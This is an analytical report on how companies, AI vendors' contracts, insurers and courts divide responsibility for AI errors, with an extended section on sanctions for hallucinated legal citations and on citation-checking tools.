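IT and security staff seem to ask vendors for access control and records more than for approval steps. When Okta asked its respondents to rank the benefits of a security standard for agents, limiting each agent to the access it needs got the highest average rank. Respondents most often cited central control over connections, followed by better audit trails. The ranking partly reflects the question, which was about Cross App Access, a protocol that Okta promotes. The protocol lets a company approve or revoke a connection between programs, but not a particular payment. Okta also reports the same 76% for the share influenced by agent controls in general and the share influenced by this protocol.

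Other surveys support this. In Zapier's *The future of AI transformation in 2026*, 200 enterprise leaders chose the most critical capability for using AI at scale. Visibility into what the systems are doing came first with 40%, while 17% chose tracing data sources and decisions. Zapier gives results for four options, none of which is an approval step. Deloitte asked which AI risks most concerned respondents' organisations, and 73% chose data privacy or security, compared with 46% for model quality and consistency. A buyer with those priorities will probably ask about data access before human review.

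In G2's interviews, by contrast, 71% named human review as their main safeguard before AI outputs reach customers or live systems, and 22% emphasised testing, monitoring and gradual rollout. These results are compatible with Okta's, because G2 asked business professionals in many roles how they work, while Okta asked security buyers about a purchase. A security department can check before buying that a product has single sign-on and a log, but whether a payment needs two signatures depends on the company's own procedures, and its accounting software may already require them. Companies may therefore want human review even when they show little demand for approval steps inside the AI tool.

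Vendors are supplying more records. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces transcripts of agent sessions and says customers want them for audits and eDiscovery, the search for electronic evidence in a lawsuit. This fits the market view, since business customers appear to get features that a private user would hardly notice. The formality view could also explain the logs, but not the access limits, which reduce the damage an agent can do whether or not anyone reads a record. Signed contracts would be better evidence than any of these surveys, because a buyer who insists on a term usually gives up something else to get it.

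### What companies say they do

Companies report very different levels of human approval for AI actions. In the Zapier survey, 26% of executives said people approve every action they feasibly can, 29% said people approve most actions, 30% said approval is reserved for high-stakes actions, and 15% said AI works without any approval (Gillespie, 2026, *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*).

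The findings of two other surveys seem to conflict with each other and with Zapier's. Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* suggests that people check most of what agents do, whereas Millares (2026) reports in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* that most large companies already let agents act alone somewhere.

| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | Main result on approval |
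|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie | 518 US directors and executives at firms with an AI policy | Zapier, which sells automation software with approval steps | 26% approve every feasible action; 15% approve none |
| G2 | 303 business professionals | G2, which sells research to software vendors | 39% review every output or step; 54% review exceptions |
| Dynatrace | 919 leaders responsible for AI agents | Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software | People verify 69% of agents' decisions; 13% of organisations use only fully autonomous agents |
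| Millares | 200 senior leaders at US and Canadian firms with 1,000 or more staff | Caylent, a cloud consultancy | 59.5% already run agents autonomously in live systems |

Much of the disagreement between Zapier's and Caylent's figures comes from differences in their questions. Zapier's categories describe a company's general approach, while Caylent's figure counts any company that runs agents autonomously in live systems. A firm could let one agent restart servers without approval and still have people approve everything its finance agent does. It would count toward both Caylent's 59.5% and the 85% of Zapier's respondents who have some human oversight.

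Dynatrace's 69% is harder to believe, because an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would need 690 human checks, or eleven and a half hours of work at a minute each. Perhaps most of these agents make few decisions, or the respondents, who were managers estimating a proportion, counted very light checks as verification. A log like Cowork's could test their estimates directly. G2's figures are also uncertain, because the share who review everything ranges from 36% to 43% in different parts of the same report.

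Zapier's sample probably overstates how common oversight is, because it excludes companies that have no AI policy. Some of Gillespie's claims also go beyond the data. She writes that firms approving every feasible action get no better output than those that check only high-stakes work, but she publishes no comparison of output. She also says most executives want a person involved whenever AI deals with the budget, although 60% were comfortable with AI approving a budget item under $1,000 without telling them first.

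In Gillespie's survey, 49% of executives at companies where AI has already caused problems said their workplace has too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% at companies without such problems. She suggests that overloaded reviewers may be approving work without reading it, or that companies that watch closely may notice more failures. Companies may also add checks after a failure, which managers then resent. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right, because it doesn't show whether the oversight or the failure came first.

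A company can also have a policy without being able to enforce it. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) claims that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents and that 35% cannot shut down a rogue one. IDC is a market-research firm, but this is a marketing post that doesn't give the sample or the questions, so the percentages deserve little weight. Companies also can't review the work of agents they don't know about. In a case from Deloitte's interviews that is more informative than IDC's figures, one AI leader discovered that the organisation had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running, because teams had built them without central tracking.

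Many companies expect to review less over time. In G2's interviews, 55% described moving to reviewing only exceptions or samples once the AI had proved reliable. Deloitte found that 82% of companies expect to fully automate at least a tenth of their jobs within three years, though people could still check the results of those automated jobs. Dynatrace's respondents expect people to stay more involved, with a long-term balance of 60% human involvement and 40% autonomy in business applications, and an even split in IT and customer support.

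Of the 200 leaders in Zapier's other survey, 98% said some critical workflows should never be fully automated, but only 4% said they will always need human approval for every workflow. On finance, 26% said AI should never manage finance or budget decisions, while 31% expected it to manage finance and procurement without human intervention. Zapier describes finance and procurement as approvals, invoices and adding new vendors under set rules, which is most of what the furniture maker's clerk does now.

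## How contracts and insurance divide the cost of AI errors

If an agent takes over the accounts clerk's work and pays the wrong account, the furniture maker will probably bear the loss under the vendor's contract. Anthropic and OpenAI publish standard terms for business customers that divide the cost of errors in much the same way.

### What the customer agrees to

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to judge whether an output suits its purpose before using or sharing it, including "where human review is appropriate". The customer must also warn its own users to check factual statements before relying on them, so a software firm that builds an invoice agent on Claude has to pass that warning on to the furniture maker. Because the terms leave the decision about human review to the customer rather than requiring it, the customer will find it hard to blame Anthropic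 if it decides badly.

Anthropic also gives no warranty that outputs are accurate or complete. A warranty is a promise about a product that lets the buyer make a claim if the promise is false. OpenAI does warrant, in the May 2025 version of its standard services agreement, that the service will broadly match its documentation. But it doesn't guarantee accuracy either, and it makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating outputs.

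Anthropic and OpenAI both limit the damages that even a customer with a valid claim can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, and both exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic's cap applies even to negligence, while OpenAI's makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI's current agreement dates from 1 January 2026 and has the same 12-month cap, according to a machine-written summary in *OpenAI business terms* from ConductAtlas, an archive of company contracts.

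Suppose the furniture maker pays £3,000 a year for an agent on terms like these, and the agent gets an account number wrong and sends £18,400 to a stranger. The company could recover at most £3,000, about 16% of the loss. For a larger customer paying £60,000 a year, the same loss would be well under the cap, but the customer would still have to show that the vendor broke a promise or was careless, and the vendor never promised a correct account number. The missing warranty therefore probably matters more than the cap for a single error, while the cap matters more when the same flaw causes errors in thousands of payments.

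The terms for agents are more explicit about supervision. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what an agent does on their behalf and for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Customers must set limits and review the agent's actions and messages. If the agent buys things, they must also monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider. The terms also say that users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its output and should not rely mainly on it in decisions about a patient.

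OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) required business customers in general to evaluate outputs, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". The 2025 agreement keeps the duty to evaluate but drops the phrase about human review. OpenAI now spells out checking mostly for agents, medicine and finance, where mistakes can be expensive.

### The losses vendors do cover

Both vendors promise to pay if someone else brings an intellectual property claim against the customer. If a photographer sues the furniture maker because an AI-generated catalogue picture copies her work, the vendor will defend the case and pay the damages, and the cap doesn't apply. This promise, called an indemnity, doesn't cover bad advice, a misdirected payment or a court fine on a lawyer for citing invented cases.

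The vendor has its own money at stake in a copyright claim, so it cares how the customer behaves. OpenAI withdraws the indemnity if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. This is good evidence for the market view's premise that whoever bears a loss will want checks against it, although here the vendor wants the customer to carry them out. The condition also gives the customer a reason to keep an audit trail showing that the features were on.

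A customer can also lose its protection by editing an output. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the customer has modified the output. On a literal reading, an employee who corrected one price in an AI-written product description could lose the customer's cover for a copyright claim about another paragraph. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that it arises from the customer's changes, so the same correction would probably not affect cover for that claim. Anthropic's wording is therefore better for a buyer that wants its reviewers to correct outputs.

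Customers also indemnify AI providers. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires them to cover third-party claims about their own applications and content. If a shopper sued OpenAI over something the furniture maker's chatbot said, the furniture maker might have to pay OpenAI's lawyers as well as its own. Anthropic requires customers to cover less, mainly claims about their inputs or about uses that break Anthropic's rules.

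Buyers can sometimes get better terms. On 30 April 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, approved its own version of the OpenAI agreement. It removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and lifts the liability cap for fraud and for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. Procurement law may explain some of these changes better than bargaining power does. Agencies are still solely responsible for evaluating outputs, so this very large buyer also bears the risk of ordinary wrong answers.

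### Who has a reason to ask for review

A vendor on these terms loses almost nothing directly when an approval screen doesn't show that a bank account is new. The vendor will improve the screen if customers ask it to or leave for a rival, and its reputation may suffer after a well-publicised fraud. But those pressures depend on customers noticing that the screen was at fault, which is difficult when the fraud looks like the clerk's mistake.

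Whether a business asks for human review depends on whether it can pass the loss on in turn. The furniture maker can't, since it still has to pay the timber supplier. Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger. A gym chain whose billing agent overcharges 5,000 members by £4 each is less exposed, because few members will notice and hardly any will sue over £4, even though they have lost £20,000 in total. In the buyer's calculation set out earlier, the vendor's terms increase the deployer's loss, but that loss is smaller when the harms to its customers are small or hidden.

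This is a reason to expect uneven demand for human review. Companies that pay suppliers, file documents in court or answer to a few large clients will probably ask for review that catches errors. Companies whose mistakes do a little harm to each of many people have much less reason to ask for it, unless a regulator can add up the harm.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

A deployer can also pay an insurer to cover the loss. General liability insurance covers claims by other people for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. Since January 2026, ISO, an organisation that writes model policy wording for US insurers, has offered exclusions for generative AI. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), these exclusions could remove cover for all of these harms when generative AI causes them. The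 exclusions are optional, so whether a business is still covered depends on its own policy.

If the furniture maker's chatbot recommended the wrong fixings for a heavy cabinet and the cabinet fell on someone, an exclusion could leave the company to pay the claim itself. The exclusion doesn't affect the £18,400, because general liability insurance doesn't cover a company's own misdirected payments.

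Other common policies have gaps too. Cyber insurance generally covers ransomware and data breaches, whether or not AI helped the attacker, but typically not financial losses caused by false AI statements, according to an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, summarised in Risk & Insurance. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance is meant for companies that supply AI tools, so it may not apply to a company that only uses one.

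Professional policies are harder to generalise about. Gallagher's *AI liability not so silent* explains that many existing policies neither exclude AI nor expressly cover it, which leaves the parties to argue about coverage after a claim. Snape's *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* reports that seven of 13 insurers of lawyers had seen more AI-related claims over the past year. The sample is small, and the increase could be as little as from one claim to two. But these claims are against professionals who used AI, and a lawyer who cannot get cover may be unable to practise.

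Specialist insurers have started to sell policies written for AI errors:

- Munich Re's aiSure backs performance warranties, for AI developers and for companies that use their own internal systems.
- Armilla launched its cover in 2025 and requires ongoing assessments of the model's quality.
- Testudo launched a policy in January 2026 for medium and large companies that deploy generative AI. It focuses on defending lawsuits, including claims for copyright infringement and bodily injury.

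The market is still small. Testudo's chief executive described generative AI cover to S&P Global as a "fairly unique niche". Demand may be growing. In a survey by Munich Re and its subsidiary ERGO, 63% of executives said they want to insure against AI risks, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. However, Munich Re sells that insurance, and executives who say they want it may not buy it.

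### Whether insurers reward human review

Insurers could do more than most buyers to encourage human review, because they could refuse to cover companies that don't check their AI outputs, or charge them more. Armilla's requirement is the closest published example, but it concerns the model's quality, not the people who check its work. Individual policies may contain stricter conditions, since insurers can add them through negotiated wording or application forms.

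Insurers find it difficult to price human review because they are still working out how to price AI risk. A Gallagher Re executive, Mr Scarratt, asked in The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, whether underwriters should estimate losses from past lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Insurance Business reports Gallagher Re's warning that insurers without independent access to the systems could charge for uncertainty instead of risk. An insurer that did so would charge careful and careless firms about the same.

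Insurance would then weaken the case for review. In the earlier invented example, where a serious error costs $20,000, a $25 review saves an uninsured buyer $120 per output. If the buyer has a policy with a $1,000 deductible (the part of each loss it pays itself), review saves it only $6, and the insurer saves the other $114. An insurer that could confirm the catch rate could afford to cut the premium by up to $114 for each reviewed output, restoring the buyer's reason to review. But an insurer that sees only an approval log can't tell whether the reviewer caught most errors or none, so it would be unwise to offer the discount.

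Insurers also worry about many policyholders making the same mistake at once. Because a few companies supply the models behind most AI tools, one flaw could lead to claims from thousands of businesses. Human reviewers could make that less likely if they worked independently and noticed different things. They would help much less if the error were plausible enough to fool nearly all of them.

### What the lawsuit counts measure

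Insurers and their brokers often justify new cover by citing a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI from 2021 to 2025. The figure comes from *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a paper Gallagher Re wrote with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo. Testudo sells AI liability cover on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, according to the Royal Gazette, so it benefits when companies fear lawsuits.

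The 978% increase starts from a small base. The paper counts just over 700 lawsuits from 2020 to 2025, with increases of 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. If the 978% compares annual filings, those numbers imply between 30 and 35 lawsuits in 2021 and around 350 in 2025. Trade publications disagree on the starting year. *Gallagher Re*, an article on a site about company-owned insurers, gives 2020, which would still mean a base of about 30. The year 2012 in the title of Intelligent Insurer's *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026) is probably a misprint.

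Other researchers count far fewer cases. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* summarises a study of federal district courts that found 22 AI-related cases filed in 2024 and 94 in 2025. A July 2026 press release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, describes a dataset of 426 cases, with 73 filed so far that year, or 86% of the 2025 total. That implies about 85 cases in 2025. All three sources show a steep rise, but their counts evidently use different definitions of an AI lawsuit.

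Many of these lawsuits are not about wrong outputs. In the Gallagher Re paper, patent claims make up 11.9% of cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy and the misuse of personal data 10.2%. Careful review of outputs will not reveal that a model infringes a patent. In the federal study, OpenAI is a defendant in 71 of 168 cases, so much of that litigation targets a developer rather than the businesses that use its tools. Product liability claims over AI outputs first appeared in meaningful numbers in the AAP dataset in the second quarter of 2026. These claims are a better guide to the cost of errors than the 978% figure, but there isn't yet enough history to price them.

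### The case that caps and exclusions raise demand

Liability caps and insurance exclusions might increase demand for human review. A deployer who can't recover a loss from the vendor or an insurer has to prevent it, and may be best placed to do so. The furniture maker knows its suppliers and can call them, whereas Anthropic can't. If the vendor refunded every misdirected payment, the clerk would have less reason to call. Companies seem to be worried about AI errors. In a separate Gallagher survey of 1,250 companies, 57% named AI errors and misinformation as a key risk, more than named any other risk.

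Insurance sellers make a related argument in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, where Hill and Pocock say companies should have both explicit AI cover and "robust governance". The paper also argues that one-sided vendor contracts strengthen "the case for deployer-focused insurance products", as quoted in Insurance Portal's *Artificial intelligence use creating a growing category of uninsured risk*. A deployer exposed by such a contract can buy insurance instead of human review, or bar the agent from handling payments.

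The argument holds for deployers like the furniture maker, who bear the loss themselves. It doesn't help the gym's members, because the gym was never going to pay most of their losses. It also gives the vendor no reason to make its review features work, since the vendor earns the same fee whether the clerk catches the strange account number or misses it. A deployer can get an approval step by demanding one, but it can't see how the vendor trained the model and usually can't redesign the screen. A buyer with enough leverage could negotiate a payment from the vendor for each fraud the screen should have flagged, which would give the vendor the kind of stake it already has in copyright claims.

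## Citation checking in legal software after court sanctions

A judge who finds an invented case in a brief can punish the lawyer who signed it, regardless of what the AI vendor's contract says about liability for errors. Judges have imposed such penalties many times since 2023, and software companies now sell tools that check a brief's citations before anyone files it. If personal penalties lead to useful review features anywhere, legal software is a likely place to find them.

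### How a false citation reaches a court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, usually by case name, volume and page. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who keeps a database of AI errors in court filings, says in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that AI models can easily fake citations because the format never changes. He adds that no lawyer knows every past case, so lawyers have to check a citation to know whether it is real.

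Some errors are harder to spot than an invented case. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis by LawDistrict, a legal-forms website, of 3,609 errors. Invented cases accounted for 53%, wrong descriptions of real cases for 26%, and false quotations for 20%.

Lawyers had a duty to check their citations before AI tools existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its accuracy. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on. The Ninth Circuit said in June 2026 that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a document that cites a made-up case, so it generally doesn't matter whether a machine or a person invented it.

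The best-known failure occurred in a lawsuit over a metal serving cart that hit a passenger's knee on an Avianca flight. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented several cases. Schwartz wasn't admitted to that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases. Schwartz had been unable to find the full text of one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, but assumed that ChatGPT had got it from somewhere.

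In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. The lawyers had stood by the cases cited in their brief for more than two months after Avianca's lawyers questioned them. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem promptly. The brief had received some human review, since a second lawyer had read and signed it, but he wasn't looking for the kind of error it contained.

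### From $5,000 to $110,204

The largest penalties have since grown a great deal. Most of the figures below come from *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a summary of the court orders published by Vaquill AI, which sells legal data. The Flycatcher figures come from Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), and the Perez-Castillo figures come from UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

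| Case | Date of orders | Money | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca | June 2023 | $5,000 | Letters to the client and to judges named in the fake opinions |
| Wadsworth v. Walmart | February 2025 | $5,000 across three lawyers | Drafter lost permission to appear in the case |
| ByoPlanet v. Johansson | July 2025 | $85,567.75 | Four cases dismissed |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky | December 2025, March 2026 | $110,204.38 | Briefs struck out, client's claims dismissed |
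| Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue | February and October 2026 | $38,877.59 | Client lost by default |
| Perez-Castillo v. Blanche | June 2026 | $5,000 | None reported |
| Lnu v. Blanche | June 2026 | $2,500 per lawyer | Six-month suspension from that court |

*Couvrette* was a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer, filed briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. Judge Mark Clarke applied the Oregon Court of Appeals' schedule of fines, which sets $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for a false quotation. The fine for 15 cases and eight quotations was $15,500. Clarke also awarded the other side $94,704.38 in legal fees. He ordered Brigandi to pay 85% of the fees and the local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, who had left the briefs entirely to Brigandi, to pay the other 15%.

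Clarke thought the set fines alone might not deter anyone, because a lawyer could decide that the time saved was worth $500 a case. He also found that the client had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, which would make this a failure to review someone else's AI text. Brigandi maintains that he never used AI. In June 2026 the court ordered him to explain why he hadn't paid the $15,500.

The typical penalty is much smaller. Vaquill AI (2026) counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's data. Only 158 of them recorded a payment above $1, and the median of those payments was $3,000. Professional sanctions appear in 116 of the 587 entries.

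Appeals courts have put more weight on honesty. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that her penalty would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a contrite lawyer received only an admonishment for two nonexistent cases and a false quotation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon firm that promptly admitted to two fake citations and avoided sanctions.

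An audit trail could be useful even after a check has failed. The Ninth Circuit wants lawyers who discover an error to tell the court at once and disclose the error's source. A firm can do that much faster if it knows who drafted the passage and which tool they used.

### What a citation checker does

Clearbrief, a legal software company, launched its Cite Check Report in December 2025. The tool runs inside Microsoft Word. According to LawNext, a legal technology blog, it first extracts every citation in the draft, both to evidence in the case and to legal authorities.

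The software then tries to match each legal citation to a real decision in databases from LexisNexis, Fastcase and vLex. If a decision is available only on a rival service such as Westlaw, the user can upload a copy. The fake *Varghese* case shows why both the case name and the page number need to match. ChatGPT placed it at page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, but Castel found that this citation belonged to a real, unrelated decision, *J.D. v. Azar*. A tool that checked only whether a decision was published at that page would have accepted the fake citation.

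Checking citations against a database also depends on keeping fake cases out of it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that after Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as a warning, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, both loaded its text with working links. They removed the text within days. Westlaw now puts an editor's note on decisions that discuss unverified citations and leaves those citations unlinked. In June 2026, Lexis began rolling out a warning with a red exclamation mark, and it plans to explain what kind of error each suspect citation contains. Both services have occasionally linked a fake case's citation to the real case at the same page, which could lead a hurried lawyer to think the citation was sound.

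Once it has the source, Clearbrief's tool compares the brief's quotations with the original text. It also scores how well each sentence matches its cited source and flags low scores. According to LawNext, the tool uses "classic" AI instead of generative AI, so it can't invent cases. It could still give a high score to a sentence that misstates the law using similar terms to the source.

At the end, the tool produces a PDF for the case file that lists the problems it found, how the associates or paralegals dealt with each one, and any notes they made, such as why they ignored a warning.

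A person still has to read the case to decide whether it supports the argument. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes a real case cited for something it doesn't establish. The case passes a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's citation service, and a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law. The reader also has to check whether a passage is the court's decision or its summary of the losing side's argument.

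Lawyers can defeat a quotation check without meaning to by removing the quotation marks around a fabricated statement of law. The software then has no quotation to compare, but the false statement is still in the brief. The amended brief in *Couvrette* kept one fabricated statement this way, and *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who did much the same.

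By LawDistrict's figures, a tool that caught every invented case and false quotation would still miss about a quarter of the errors. That share may be growing, because the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the errors are now often false quotations and statements of law attributed to real cases.

### What researchers have measured

In 2023 some vendors of legal research tools promised much more than they could deliver. Magesh, Surani and colleagues quote Casetext on "eliminating" hallucinations and LexisNexis on "hallucination-free" citations. Their study, first released in 2024, found hallucination rates between 17% and 33% in leading legal research tools. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study seems to have tested older versions. However, an error-filled brief in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, came from CoCounsel, a current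 Westlaw tool.

In a more recent test of general models, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gave several OpenAI models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. The center's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

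At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain 1.3 invented cases on average. If the errors were independent, about 74% of such briefs would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult topics and OpenAI has since released newer models. But even a small error rate per citation makes it risky to file a long brief unchecked.

Both studies measured how often AI tools produce errors, not how often a citation checker catches them. Clearbrief's launch announcement, as LawNext reports it, gives no catch rate either. Checking whether a case exists is fairly simple, so a tool with a complete database should do it well. The support score is much harder to judge without a test on briefs containing known errors.

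### Did sanctions lead to the product?

Clearbrief's chief executive, Jacqueline Schafer, told LawNext that judges are penalising partners for citation errors they didn't personally make, and that her company built the report to give partners the documented proof that courts demand. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, has also publicised sanctions and reported 22 cases involving nonexistent citations in about a month of 2025.

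Vendors have an obvious reason to mention sanctions, since lawyers who fear them are more likely to buy. Still, Clearbrief's product fits unusually well with the explanation that sanctions increased demand for citation checking. It addresses the error that judges punish, and its report helps the person who signs the filing. The product also records how a paralegal resolved each warning, which a company would have had little reason to include if it only wanted to speed up drafting.

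Schafer overstates what courts want, though. Judges have demanded accurate citations much more consistently than proof of checking. She also says of the signing partner, "The partner doesn't have to change anything, really." A partner who relies on the PDF without opening the cases would be in a similar position to LoDuca, who trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. LoDuca would at least have seen from the PDF which cases nobody could find, so the Cite Check Report is a better safeguard than a bare signature. It also has the kind of assurance value the formality view predicts.

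### Who gets caught

Most people who file false citations don't buy legal software. Of the 1,492 American cases in Charlotin's database in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves. They have no law licence to lose and often can't afford a lawyer.

Among lawyers, solo practitioners and small firms account for around 90% of sanctioned filings by some counts, partly because so many lawyers work in small firms. Charlotin's database doesn't record firm size, and Vaquill found that only 117 of its 587 lawyer entries named the AI tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, but 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers, so paying for a professional research tool doesn't remove the need to check its output.

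Large firms have also filed invented citations. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) recounts that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American firms, apologised to a federal judge for them in April 2026. Morgan & Morgan, a national personal-injury firm, is a more awkward example for the market view because it ran its own AI platform. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, that platform invented eight of the nine cases cited in the firm's motions. Three lawyers signed the motions even though the firm controlled the tool and its lawyers bore the penalty, with no contract separating the people who could add a check from the people who needed one.

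The firm withdrew the motions, paid the other side's fees and adopted new policies, which the judge counted in its favour. The $5,000 in fines was probably trivial to a firm of that size, but the damage to one lawyer's reputation lasted. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let T. Michael Morgan appear in a case there because of *Wadsworth*.

Some lawyers ask AI to check their work instead of checking it themselves. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases didn't exist. In Louisiana, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result unread, with seven false or misrepresented quotations still in it. He could have opened the cases in a few minutes. A general chatbot asked to improve a brief can't be relied on to verify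 it, because nothing forces the chatbot to compare the text with a source.

### Why the count rose and then fell

Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings worldwide by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. American cases reached 574 in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. The worldwide quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

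Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 it shows for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters. The database also leaves out many errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most state trial court decisions never reach the usual databases.

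The earlier rise probably had several causes. Lawyers started using AI much more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges also learned what to look for. Opposing lawyers, who have the best reason to check citations, often didn't check them. In a New York appeal in June 2026, neither of the opposing lawyers had told the court about at least three apparently fictitious cases, and the judges told them they should have.

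Price was not much of an obstacle to checking, since Hicks's organisation, the non-profit Free Law Project, offers free tools, and Schwartz knew in 2023 that free sites existed. Time was a bigger obstacle. If a long brief has a 74% chance of containing an invented case, and one in ten briefs with an invented case costs the lawyer the median $3,000 in fines and fee awards, the expected cost is about $220. That may be less than the lawyer would charge for the hour it takes to read the cases. This estimate excludes suspension and lost clients, which a busy lawyer may also overlook.

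Charlotin credits the recent decline largely to better AI models and tools. He sells a citation checker called Pelaikan, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), so he has some stake in that explanation. But he also told Robert that there aren't many of these cases, all things considered, which does little to promote his product.

Charlotin's data allow a rough test of whether sanctions and paid checkers caused the decline. If they did, lawyers should have improved faster than people representing themselves. Self-represented people accounted for about 60% of the American cases in early June 2026, and about 58% of the roughly 430 American cases he added between then and mid-October. That share hardly changed, which is easier to explain by better models helping everyone than by penalties changing lawyers' habits. The additions include some older decisions, so a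 later count could show a different pattern.

### What courts and legislatures now require

American courts don't agree on whether lawyers should certify that they have checked their filings. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required a person to check any AI text in filings against print reporters or traditional databases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lawyers embrace AI tools amid lack of uniform rules in courts*. The Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a certification rule for all its lawyers. The Ninth Circuit imposed one for two years, but only on the firm it sanctioned in *Lnu*.

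In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules so that filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* also covers real cases if the legal point isn't reasonably related to the case cited for it. A lawyer who checks only that the cases exist could therefore still face sanctions in Oregon.

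California's SB 574, as the state Senate passed it, would require lawyers to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material and correct any hallucinations. Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message* notes that the vote came two weeks after the California Supreme Court intervened in a case where a prosecutor had cited three invented cases and blamed "scrivener's errors". The bill would also bar lawyers from putting confidential client information into AI tools, which could complicate using an AI checker on a draft brief.

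Under a "reasonable steps" standard like California's, a stored checking report would be useful evidence for a lawyer who missed an error. It would help less under Florida's wording, because the citation would still be wrong. Lawyers would therefore probably buy more checking reports under a rule like California's, while a rule like Florida's gives them a stronger reason to buy a tool that catches errors, or to read the cases.

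## Clinician sign-off in medical software

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted visit note takes responsibility for it, much as a lawyer does for a brief, but has less to check it against. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a database, but a doctor checking what a patient said about her medicines may have only a recording and their own memory of the visit, after seeing a dozen other patients since.

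### Who decides what a hospital buys

A hospital's security staff and lawyers ask an AI vendor much the same questions as their counterparts at any other business. But clinical leaders usually have a say too, and ask whether the software is safe and saves time. Records staff work out how its output will enter the electronic health record, the hospital's main store of patient information.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* requires health-care organisations to keep patients' electronic records physically in the United States, even when a cloud company stores them. A Texas hospital would have to turn down a vendor that could keep those records only in Ireland, however good its notes were.

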